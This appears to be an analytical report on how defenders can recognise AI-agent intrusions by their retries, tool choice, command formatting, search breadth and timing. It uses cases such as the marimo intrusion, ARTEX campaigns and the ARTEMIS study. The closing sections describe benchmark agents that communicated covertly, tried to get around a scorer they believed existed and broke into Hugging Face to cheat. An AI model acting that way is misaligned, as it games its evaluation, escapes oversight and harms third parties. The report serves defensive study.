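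Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, applied both a strict and a loose measure to a newer agent, comparing two generations of PentestGPT, a widely used penetration-testing framework. The older one ran on the open model Kimi K2.5, with a person carrying out its commands but making no decisions. It got stuck in three runs on two practice machines, and each time it kept varying a tactic that was not working. In one run it spent about ten cycles guessing passwords. The newer, autonomous version ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and solved all three practice machines every time. The researchers needed a longer target to see it fail, and they ran it on that target three times with Claude Opus 5.

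| Source | What counts as a repeat | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* | The same tool call, unchanged, three or more turns in a row | 12.4% of one model's samples, 28.9% of the other's |
| Yu and colleagues | Any action, assumption or strategy that had already failed in the same run | 66.7% of failed runs |
| Lovelace and colleagues, long target | A task with the same objective as an earlier one | None in three runs |
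| Lovelace and colleagues, long target | Any return to a service already examined | 20 to 25 times per run |

The last two rows describe the same three runs, which is a very small sample. The agent kept returning to the two services that the target exposed, each time with a slightly different question and after recording new evidence. It used up its budget without getting full control of the machine. The strict measure compares the objectives of planned tasks, so individual requests within those tasks may still have been identical.

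Repeating the exact same action can also be reasonable. In one of the joint exercise's published examples, an agent entered "HEAD NORTH" three times, which may have been the right way to move through a puzzle.

Many retries change only the details of the failed attempt, which puts them between exact repetition and a new approach. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on lateral movement in a small imitation of a company network. Some runs went into long loops of attempts that differed only superficially and failed in the same way. One task took nine attempts and 11 minutes. In another, the agent tried 15 times to obtain an administrator's credentials, using variations on three templates, without producing evidence of success. A rule that compares the text of commands may treat 15 such attempts as separate events, while one that compares the resulting errors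 may group them as a single problem.

Claude Opus 4.5 did better in another run. It also failed to obtain the administrator's credentials, but it found a different route to the protected file and completed 19 of the 20 tasks it had set itself.

### Loops that the victim cannot see

Some repetition comes from the harness. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), which tested older models and systems, attributes 68% of looping to instructions with no explicit stop condition, 22% to components that did not share memory, and only 10% to a model's tendency to repeat "safe" steps.

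*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 endless-loop failures found by scanning the code of 6,549 agent projects. In every case, the code set no firm limit on repetition. The rate is about one failure per hundred projects, though a code scan can find only the kinds of loop its designers anticipated. The sample covered agent projects in general, and attackers' harnesses may be better or worse.

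In one of these loops, a program repeatedly prompts the model for a plan until the reply has the right format. If an attacker's harness did this, the victim would see no repetition, because the loop runs between the harness and the model. The victim's log would show a pause, which an analyst could easily mistake for a person thinking. Yu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent kept retrying a failed edit to its own attack script despite an explicit warning not to. Those retries would not have reached the target either. Laboratory counts of loops therefore overstate how much repetition a defender can observe.

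A newer model does not reliably stop agents from repeating mistakes. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1, the share of failed runs with repeated mistakes fell from 75.9% to 39.0% in PentestAgent but rose from 51.8% to 82.2% in the original PentestGPT. PentestGPT failed less often with the newer model, and the runs that still failed were probably on harder targets, which may explain part of the rise. But the contrast suggests that the same model can behave quite differently in different harnesses.

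### Forgetting and giving up

An agent may also repeat a step because it has lost track of an earlier result. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that this was the most common cause of failure in the early PentestGPT experiments, accounting for 74 of 195 trials, or 38%. Deng, Liu and colleagues found forgotten context in 18% of 200 failed runs from five systems in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026). The two studies used different tasks and categories, so the lower figure is only weak evidence of improvement. An agent that forgets a password it has already found may search for it again or fail to log in, and both can leave traces on the target.

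Deng and colleagues attribute another 16% of failures to committing too early to one line of attack, and 12% to a poor balance between exploring and attacking. In a further 12%, agents completed individual stages but could not connect them. The remaining 42% came mostly from simpler problems, such as missing tools and wrong syntax.

Lovelace and colleagues tested whether better memory would help by giving both generations of PentestGPT a record of what they had already examined. The record improved neither, and it nearly tripled the older system's reasoning time per cycle. It could not help the newer agent, which had not been forgetting anything on those short targets. The older system sometimes forgot, but more often it had the necessary clue and failed to use it. In one run, it found a file whose name was the password but tried the file's contents as the password instead.

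Agents also differ in when they stop. In the joint exercise, one model gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, and a second did so in fewer than 10%. The second model usually ran until it had used its whole budget, which happened in about 81% of its failures on the harder set of puzzles. Doubling the budget barely improved its results. So a victim could see one agent stop early and another continue for hours, even though both had the same goal and tools.

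Giving up was sometimes reasonable. In 40% of the failures by the model that gave up more often, a keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file or an unresponsive service. Some of those puzzles may have been much harder than intended, although the researchers thought that more capable models could have worked around the faults.

Failure also made the agents more active. Under the standard instructions, failed runs averaged 133 messages, compared with 28 for successful runs. An agent that gets in quickly may therefore leave far fewer traces than one that never gets in.

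### More retries, or different ones

The evidence that agents retry differently from people is stronger than the evidence that they retry more. Agents can make many attempts, but these failure analyses don't include human retry counts on the same tasks, so they can't show that agents make more attempts than people do. In the DeepSeek session, one of the few cases where a person and an agent worked in the same operation, it was the person who kept returning to the same target.

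There is direct evidence that agents vary their retries. JADEPUFFER changed its scripts in response to particular errors, the DeepSeek agent changed products, and the newest agents that Lovelace and colleagues tested never repeated a planned task. The incident reports may make agents look more adaptable than they are, because Clark chose sequences that showed the agent's autonomy and described only a few of more than 600 payloads. The laboratory figures may make agents look less adaptable than they are, because Yu and colleagues found their high rate of repeated mistakes in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

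Agents that change their approach after a failure don't necessarily improve it, as the 15 failed attempts to get one administrator's credentials show. Defenders may find this kind of failure the easiest to recognize because it produces many slightly different errors on one system within minutes, while an agent that reads the error correctly may leave only one.

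## Tool choice and the form of commands

Even when every step of an intrusion succeeds and leaves no errors to study, telemetry shows which programs the intruder ran and the form of its commands. Agents mostly use familiar programs. Cyberwarzone's *GTG-1002* lists the tools in that campaign as network scanners, exploitation frameworks, password crackers and programs for analyzing compiled software, all widely available. According to Faisal, the agents in Unit 42's November 2026 review also relied on well-known open-source tools, including public exploits for known flaws in Linux.

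### Why agents use ordinary tools

Public tools probably suit agents better because a language model learns largely from public text, which includes many manuals, tutorials and forum answers about those tools but nothing about a program that one group wrote and kept private. An operator who wanted an agent to use a private tool would have to explain it in the agent's instructions and hope that the model could understand its errors. Administration tools have the further advantage that many are already on the victim's machines. They also take commands and return results as text, which suits a language model.

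One agent in Unit 42's review tried five techniques in a row to gain more control over a machine. It turned to custom exploits, which it compiled on the target, only when precompiled ones failed.

Human intruders also have good reasons to prefer ordinary tools, and they preferred them before agents existed. CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, a figure that covers intruders of every kind. So defenders can't tell from the use of an ordinary tool whether the intruder is an agent or a person.

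### Less evidence about the attacker

A tool helps to identify an attacker only if some attackers use it much more than others do. In an invented example, an analyst who hasn't yet looked at the tools thinks there is a 10% chance that group A carried out an intrusion. Group A uses a certain tool in 60% of its intrusions, and everyone else uses it in 5% of theirs. Finding the tool multiplies the odds by 60/5 = 12, from 1:9 to 12:9, so the probability rises to 57%. Now suppose that agents make the tool popular, so everyone else uses it in 40% of their intrusions. Finding it then multiplies the odds by 60/40 = 1.5, and the probability rises only to 14%.

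ARTEX is an open-source framework in which language models carry out penetration tests. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reports an FBI notice that attackers have used it since at least August 2026 against organizations in manufacturing, finance, government, defense, healthcare and other sectors. *Inside ARTEX* (Check Point, 2026) describes growing use by cybercriminals and counts 2,557 systems that had hosted the framework, 1,608 of them live and open to the public internet. Some of those systems may belong to people doing legitimate tests. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarizes a CrowdStrike report on VAPOR PANDA, a group linked to China that used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. An analyst who finds traces of ARTEX can't tell from them alone whether the attacker was VAPOR PANDA or a criminal who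 downloaded the same software.

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes break-ins that used Cairn, another framework like ARTEX. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) notes that in September the more advanced attackers were only beginning to move from prompting models to building agents. By October 30, Google was publishing advice on dealing with ARTEX and similar frameworks.

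These frameworks also make it harder to judge an attacker's skill. Chaining reconnaissance, vulnerability tests and follow-up steps used to take experience, but according to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the frameworks can now do this for less skilled attackers.

Knowing the tool still helps defenders notice an attack. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Amazon executives see recognizable traces in the tools, even though the attackers who use them can blend in.

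Some attackers who use AI bring their own malware. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes one campaign with custom malware, and the Russian group GTG-20006 had agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Custom malware is now weaker evidence that a group can afford programmers, because a model can do much of the programming.

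### Commands written for a model to read

Two intruders who use the same program may still write their commands differently. Suppose an intruder on a server wants to know which users exist, which programs are running and what a folder contains. A person would probably run three commands one at a time, since each result appears on the screen under its command. If a listing is too long, the person stops reading.

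An agent that sends all three commands together saves two waits for the model. The three results then come back as a single block of text, so a label or dividing line between them helps. Cutting long results short also helps, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and the operator usually pays for every word it reads.

None of this is unique to agents. An administrator who writes a script to check a hundred servers overnight will probably label and shorten the output too, because nobody will be watching the screen. A command's form is better evidence that its output went to a program or file than that a model read it.

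### The marimo intrusion of May 10, 2026

The most detailed public argument from the form of commands comes from Sysdig, five weeks before its report on JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes what he calls the first agent-driven intrusion that Sysdig's researchers had captured. It went as follows:

1. The attacker broke in through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser, which the victim had left reachable from the internet.
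2. The attacker searched the machine for credentials and took two that worked for the victim's cloud account.
3. Using these, the attacker listed the secrets stored in the cloud account and retrieved a login key. This stage included a burst of 12 requests in 22 seconds from 11 network addresses, so a rule counting requests per address would have seen no more than two from any of them.
4. The key opened a gateway server, through which staff reach the company's internal machines. The attacker ran eight short sessions there.
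5. In the last of these sessions the attacker copied the structure and contents of an internal database.

Clark attributes only the later stages to an agent, and does not claim that one carried out the initial break-in. His timeline gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18:23:44 | First connection to marimo | 0 |
| 18:24:14 | Search for credentials begins | 30 s |
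| 19:26:31 | First request to the cloud account | 62 min 47 s |
| 19:26:52 | First request for the login key | 63 min 8 s |
| 19:30:30 | First login to the gateway server | 66 min 46 s |
| 19:32:23 | Last database command | 68 min 39 s |

The timeline contradicts some of the text around it. Clark writes that the whole attack took under an hour, and *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) repeats this, but the listed events span almost 69 minutes. Clark also writes that four minutes passed between the search for credentials and the first cloud request, but the timeline shows 62. He may have meant the time from the first cloud request to the first gateway login, which was 3 minutes 59 seconds.

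Most of the 69 minutes was a pause. According to a note in the timeline, the first cloud request came 48 minutes after the marimo session ended, so the session lasted about 15 minutes. The stages from the first cloud request to the last database command took another six minutes. The attacker was therefore visibly active for about 21 minutes, and the sessions on the gateway server took only 113 seconds of that.

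Clark attributes the gap to the attacker moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another. A person could easily have done that by hand in the hour available. Alger's statement that the attack was driven entirely by AI is therefore hard to accept, and it goes further than Clark's own claim.

### Four arguments for an agent

Clark agrees that speed shows only that the attack was automated. He tries to show that a model composed the commands during the attack, rather than someone writing them beforehand. His four arguments, all based mainly on the commands sent to the gateway server, have to rule out both a careful script and a skilled person pasting in prepared commands.

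Nothing on the gateway server showed which application the database belonged to, yet the intruder asked for a table called "credential". In the final command, the intruder asked for six tables at once. Their names suggested Langflow, the tool through which JADEPUFFER's agent got in, but Langflow has no "credential" table. Clark argues that a tested script would not contain such a mismatch, and that an agent was guessing from its general knowledge of similar applications.

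The timeline suggests a simpler explanation. Eight seconds before asking for the credential table, the intruder had asked the database for a list of its tables. If the list arrived, the intruder did not have to guess table names, and Clark writes that the intruder did find a credential table. This would also explain the mismatch, since the names would have come from the database and not from Langflow. An agent could have picked the names from the list, but so could a person in eight seconds, or a script that searched the list for promising words. The choice of tables therefore does little to show which of the three was responsible.

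One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese that Clark translates as "See what else we can do." Computers ignore comments, but this one is some evidence against a fixed script, because "what else" makes most sense after a person or a model has looked at earlier results. Still, a script's author could have left it in as a heading.

A person could also have left the comment. Clark argues that nobody could do so while working from six network addresses at intervals of less than a second. But he also writes that a block of commands arrived every ten seconds, and the five blocks he gives times for came 8 to 22 seconds apart. A person couldn't type the commands that fast but could paste them. The six addresses belonged to a service that relays traffic from many locations, so they show only that the intruder used the service. The language of the comment is poor evidence of nationality,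 because it could reflect the operator's instructions or the model's tendencies. The first connection came from an address registered in Indonesia.

**Output shaped for a machine.** Clark lists five signs in the commands:

- They printed dividing lines between results.
- They limited the length of some results.
- They turned off the feature that shows long output one screen at a time.
- They threw away error messages.
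- The last command bundled six database queries into one request.

Clark accepts that a well-made script could contain any one of these signs, but considers the combination clear evidence of AI. The combination is weaker evidence than it would be if the signs were independent, because anyone who sends commands in batches and collects the output has a reason for nearly all of them.

The signs are also less consistent than the list suggests. Two of the three published database commands returned error messages along with the results. The command that copied six tables did not limit the length of its output, although Clark explains the limits in other commands as a way to keep a model's context window clear. An agent might well limit results while exploring and remove the limit when stealing data, but so might a person. The signs are stronger evidence against a person who types commands and reads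 the answers on a screen than against the other two possible attackers.

The intruder reused values from the results of earlier commands. It read the database password from a file 13 seconds before using it. In the cloud account, it listed the secrets and chose which one to retrieve about 20 seconds later. A script that only replays fixed commands could not have done this. However, a script can extract a password from a file with a known format, and Clark concedes that enough programming would produce the same behavior. People also routinely reuse earlier results.

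He also argues that the intruder took values from earlier output when this was easy and guessed when it was hard, a mixture he considers typical of a model. This would be good evidence, but his example of a guess is the credential table, which the intruder may have read from the list.

An agent is still the best explanation for the sessions on the gateway server. A script would have to extract passwords and choose tables on a network its author had probably never seen, and it would also have to contain a stray remark. A person would need prepared blocks of commands and would have to fill in new values within seconds. Both are possible. A person could also have pasted in commands from a chatbot, which would produce the same remarks and formatting, though Clark does not discuss this. The eight seconds between two of the database commands leave little time to copy output to a chatbot and a command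 back, but the other gaps are longer. So the evidence makes an agent likely, but not certain enough to call "clear-cut", as Clark does.

The difference matters less for his prediction about costs. "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI," he writes. For each new kind of target, an operator with a script has to do more programming, while one with an agent mostly has to pay for more use of the model.

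### The traces in Unit 42's campaigns

Clark expects agents to leave a different pattern on every target, because an agent composes its commands for the system it is attacking. A fixed script, by contrast, repeats itself exactly, including its typing errors, so a defender who has seen it once can search for it elsewhere.

In Unit 42's review of more than 10 campaigns, Dekel and Fakterman found that the attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Faisal reports that the agents in every campaign grouped their shell commands under headings set off by rows of symbols. They also wrote more comments than the code needed. In more than half of the campaigns, their scripts contained visible notes explaining, step by step, what the agents were doing and why.

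Commands also came faster after an agent took over from a person. The median gap between them fell from 23.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

The campaigns reached government bodies and companies in logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education. In one of them, an agent broke into a Linux server and then used stolen credentials to enter a Windows server. Within two minutes it began planting web shells there, and over the next 26 minutes it put five variants in more than 40 places. In another, an agent inside the cloud account of an American hospitality and gaming company listed 20 services across eight regions. When it found the names of the storage areas, it immediately targeted payment and financial data. Clark saw the same reuse of earlier results in the marimo intrusion.

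People made the main decisions here too. They provided the first access and told the agents what to attack, such as a payment system. The agents reported back in formats meant for other programs, which supports the idea that their output goes to a machine.

Clark and Unit 42 can both be right about patterns, because the content of the commands varied from target to target while their style recurred. Faisal reports that the variation in content leaves no stable pattern for linking an attack to a particular group. A style shared by unrelated campaigns is more likely to come from the model or the harness than from the operator, and researchers have tried to identify models statistically from such traits.

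It is less clear how reliably the headings indicate an agent. Unit 42 found them in every campaign in the review, but that would be expected if it used them to choose the campaigns. Faisal gives no figure for how often they appear in attacks by people or in the ordinary work of administrators, many of whom now have models write their scripts. Once a defender has confirmed an intrusion, headings and notes are useful evidence of what kind of attacker was responsible, but using them to trigger alerts could produce many false alarms.

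A log that records only which programs start may miss these comments and headings, because the shell, the program that reads the commands, skips comments and can print a heading without starting another program. Sysdig could quote the Chinese remark because it had a recording of the commands themselves.

### Who wrote the code, and who ran it

Defenders now often treat comments in attack code as a sign of AI. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) lists them among the signals that an autonomous agent was behind an operation, and cites JADEPUFFER, whose code included comments on why it prioritized certain databases. The argument is that models explain their code by default, while people who write malware rarely do, since an explanation mainly helps the defenders who analyze it.

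This is reasonable evidence about who wrote the code, but a script written by a model can run without one, as a case from February 2026 shows. An attacker downloaded and ran a Python script on a honeypot operated by the security company Darktrace. Bill and Jones (2026), in *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell*, found thorough comments throughout the script. Its opening lines described it as a network scanner for "Educational/Research Purpose Only", and they infer from this that the attacker got a model to cooperate by claiming to be doing research. They also ran parts of the script through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text, which rated the code as probably AI-generated.

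The disclaimer is weak evidence that a model was involved, because people who publish attack code have long used the same one, with or without a model. GPTZero's result also adds little, since Bill and Jones give no error rate for it on code like this. The density of the comments is better evidence, because they could compare it with the many other malware samples they had analyzed.

Nothing suggests that a model took part in the attack itself. The script generated addresses, tested each one for a single known flaw and, where the test succeeded, installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. A programmer could have written the same steps years ago. The script also could not spread from an infected machine to others, which is unusual for malware aimed at Docker, the container software that the honeypot left open to the internet. Bill and Jones conclude that the attacker used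 a separate program to spread it, possibly from a home internet connection in India, though they warn that the connection may have been a relay. The campaign had infected 91 machines and earned about £5.

This was a fixed script, and defenders could treat it as one. The comments did not change what it did on a victim's machine. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) likewise reports that existing behavior-based products stop AI-written code before it runs, although her employer sells such products.

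The reverse mistake is also possible. An agent that uses only standard tools may leave no comments of its own, because people wrote those tools long ago. A defender who looks for heavily commented code would miss the agent, even if a model chose every step.

A comment can help identify who ran an attack if it mentions a fact that its author could have learned only during the attack. A script that explains in general how to search a database could be months old, but a comment about an error that the victim's server returned 20 seconds earlier must have been written within those 20 seconds. A person with a chatbot might just manage that once, but would find it much harder to keep up over hundreds of commands with a median gap of 1.4 seconds.

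## Breadth of search and the loss of human habits

Comments and formatting can help show who wrote a single command. Defenders also look at an intruder's behavior over whole days, including which targets it tries, how long it stays with a difficult one and when it goes quiet. These habits depend on human limits of attention and stamina, and on what the intruder wants from a particular victim. AI agents differ from human intruders on all of these points, but less clearly than one might expect.

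### Ten people and ARTEMIS on one network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several agents test the same live network at a large research university. The network belonged to the computer science department and had about 8,000 machines, most running Unix. Each professional received a student-level account and $2,000 for up to ten hours of work within four days.

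The researchers also built their own agent system, ARTEMIS. A supervisor hands out tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

Each finding earned points for severity (from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical flaw) and for technical complexity. A tester who exploited a flaw earned D + E for complexity, where D is the difficulty of detecting the flaw and E is the difficulty of exploiting it. A tester who only confirmed that the flaw existed earned D − 0.2E. For example, a critical flaw with invented values of D = 3 and E = 5 would earn 3 + 5 + 8 = 16 points if exploited and 3 − 1 + 8 = 10 if only confirmed.

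| Tester | Submissions | Valid | Complexity | Severity | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best person | 13 | 100% | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| Second-best person | 8 | 100% | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
| Third-best person | 13 | 100% | 21.8 | 64 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |

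The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten people. Ten people and one run per agent are too few for a statistical test, and the winner had studied the network from outside before the official start. The models date from 2025, so repeating the comparison with current models would probably favor the agents more.

The people were much more reliable. By the paper's percentages, they made 71 submissions and got two wrong, while the two versions of ARTEMIS made 22 and got seven wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS received the code for a successful request and so reported that it had logged in with default passwords. The server had sent it back to the login page, as anyone looking at a browser would have seen.

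### Many leads, followed less far

Human testers and ARTEMIS followed much the same routine of scanning, choosing a target, probing it and trying to exploit it. The main difference was that when a scan turned up another promising lead, ARTEMIS started a sub-agent to investigate it in the background and carried on. It ran 2.82 sub-agents at once on average, and eight at the peak. One of the best human testers, by contrast, noted a vulnerable directory server that other testers reported, but never went back to it.

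A defender might therefore see an agent system examine several machines closely at the same time, whereas one person would mostly examine them one by one. Overlapping scans are poor evidence of this because some of the people also left scans running while they worked on something else.

ARTEMIS often moved on too quickly after finding a flaw. It tended to report the flaw and look elsewhere, while the best people tended to use it to get further into the network. Eight of the ten people managed to run code on a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a system for controlling a computer remotely through a web page. ARTEMIS had trouble with the graphical interface. It looked up known problems with the software and reported some minor configuration errors, but missed the serious flaw.

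Working without a browser helped ARTEMIS in another case. Six people found a flaw in a server-management device with a modern web page. An older device had the same flaw, but its outdated encryption made browsers refuse to load the page. All the humans gave up on it, while both versions of ARTEMIS connected through a text-based tool and got in.

Not every agent in the study kept working for long. Running GPT-5, Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes, and another agent system, CyAgent, did so in just under two hours. ARTEMIS, with the same model, ran longer because its harness summarizes progress, clears the model's context and resumes the work.

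The study can't show whether defenders would have caught the agents sooner than the people, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked.

### Six hundred firewalls and no persistence

An attacker can search very widely without an autonomous agent. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026, or about 15 a day. The attacker used at least two commercial language models to plan the attacks, write tools and suggest commands, but got in through weak passwords on management pages left open to the internet, without exploiting any software flaw.

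Amazon's investigators could read the attacker's notes on a publicly accessible server. The notes record repeated failures against better-defended networks, where the owners had patched the services or closed the ports. The attacker could not adapt the models' plans to different conditions or debug a failed exploit. In at least one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's internal network and asked how to get further. But AWS found that when the attacker met strong defenses, "they simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting."

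AWS attributes this to limited skill. It also makes economic sense for an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firewall in 50 has a weak password and that testing one takes a minute. The attacker then succeeds every 50 minutes on average. If breaking into a well-defended network takes 20 hours of work and succeeds half the time, each success takes 40 hours on average. Persisting makes sense only if the well-defended victim is worth at least 48 times as much as an easy one.

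Whether an intruder persists is therefore better evidence of how much it values a particular victim than of whether it is a person. A person moved on in the firewall campaign, but in the DeepSeek campaign the person was the one who persisted.

### Hundreds of agents change direction

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 provides the best record of how agents divide their attention without human direction. OpenAI had given its models the tasks in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

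OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had little means of knowing that so many agents were involved. In its own reconstruction, quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it calls its intruder "the agent".

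Until the early hours of July 11, the agents were spread over many projects, most of them attempts to cheat on the benchmark. At about 04:40 UTC, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose files. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it. The share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90% within the day. Some agents coordinated the work and assigned separate parts of it to others. In under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrative control of several clusters of machines.

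ARTEMIS divided its effort among many leads, but these agents concentrated theirs when one lead proved much better than the rest. They still tried many things that didn't work, and Fortune (2026) reports, citing Hugging Face, that most of the recorded actions failed. Each additional path the agents test gives defenders more records to sort through.

OpenAI's technical report advises organizations to stop assuming that attackers have human limits on attention and coordination. This is sound advice against a well-funded attacker, but attention still costs money. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, so 700 copies would cost around $12,700 an hour. This figure is only a rough guide because the two systems are so different. An attacker who steals access to a victim's models, as in Unit 42's ten-hour case, pays nothing.

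### Working hours and fatigue

An office worker's schedule would leave a gap at the weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recorded actions for each day, which can be set beside the events that METR and OpenAI describe:

| July 2026 | Actions | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Agents reach the internet and set up a base outside Hugging Face |
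| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials online |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Agents get a server to disclose files, then run code |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at about 01:30 UTC |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |

The weekend made up about 45% of the recorded period but 66% of the actions. The timing of the decisive discovery can explain this peak, since METR's timeline shows that it happened to come on a Saturday morning. An analyst could easily have suspected a deliberate choice, because human attackers sometimes choose weekends, when fewer defenders are at work. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

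The counts rose and fell with discoveries, spending limits and the unexplained event that stopped so many agents on Sunday. An analyst who tried to infer a time zone from them would therefore be misled, although Friday's drop is as steep as one that a night's sleep might cause. Human schedules had an indirect effect, because OpenAI launched further groups of agents on July 10 and 11. The effect was stronger in the GTG-1002 campaign, because its agents had to wait for operators who kept office hours.

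The agents showed little sign of anything like fatigue. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task, and that they were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work on a task and the harder it was. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When the agents met an impossible task, they looked for a way around it instead of stopping as a tired person would, and so ended up in another company's network.

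This may be an extreme case. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and other models stop much sooner. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives a general warning to watch for accounts belonging to software that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human."

### Sunk cost and other biases

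People often stay with a failing plan because of the work they have already put into it, a tendency psychologists call the sunk cost effect. An intruder who has spent two days on one server may spend a third day on it even though an easier server is available. A defender who could provoke this mistake would gain time.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, runs a program called ReSCIND to find ways to turn such weaknesses against attackers. One of its projects is GAMBiT. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) examines cognitive biases in people who attacked a practice network. A companion paper, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers the design of "cognitive sensors" and "triggers" and their effect on attackers' behavior.

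The experiments had human subjects, so a trigger that works in them would need to be tested separately on agents, and there is reason to expect a different result. A decoy that rewards an intruder with slow progress might hold a person for a day. If an operator runs eight agents and the decoy holds one, the other seven carry on and the operator loses only part of the budget.

The Hugging Face agents also gave up methods easily. Hundreds of them dropped projects they had worked on for a day or more as soon as a better one appeared. The agent that founded the message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. Others ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. These agents often needed some persuasion, and the agents recruiting them looked for those with little budget left or little hope of a valid score. This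 is close to the opposite of the sunk cost fallacy, since the agents that had already used most of their budget were the most willing to sacrifice what remained.

The agents were much less willing to give up the goal. According to METR, they could already work out the secret strings for their tasks, but they didn't submit them because they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject any string obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but the agents spent days trying to get around it, and broke into another company to do so.

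Defenders can still mislead agents, even if exploiting sunk cost is the wrong way to do it. A shared false belief may be more effective against a group of agents than against separate people, because agents pass it on so quickly. It might also be harder to plant, because agents can check claims independently, as one did with the discovery before hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face.

### An intrusion without an adversary

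Analysts usually ask what an intruder wants, because the answer helps them predict the next step. A thief goes for payment data or backups, and a spy goes for mailboxes. No person wanted anything from Hugging Face, and the accounts of what the agents were after changed as more evidence came in:

| Published (2026) | Source | Main evidence | Stated motive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Its own systems and a log of the attacker's actions | None |
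| July 21 | OpenAI | Early findings about its own models | To get the benchmark's solutions |
| July 27 | Hugging Face | A fuller reconstruction from the same kinds of record | To cheat by stealing the solutions |
| August 26 | METR | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and the message board | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |

The first of these, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), treats the intruder as an unknown attacker. The company didn't know which model was involved and reported the incident to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The two companies discovered the connection on July 20, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility a day later.

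METR's account of the motive is the most convincing, because it explains why agents that already had the answers would attack Hugging Face. However, there was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI's technical report, published the same month, still describes the aim as finding or stealing solutions. With 700 agents, there is no reason to expect only one aim, and they may well have had both.

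The intruder's motive was easier to infer from what it took than from what it could have taken. The agents gained control of production machines, credentials for several cloud services and private source code. A criminal could have used that access to demand a ransom, and a spy could have used it to tamper with software that many other companies use. But according to Schneier on Security's extract, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Those names were a clue to the real motive, but only an analyst who considered that someone might break into a company to pass a test would have recognized it.

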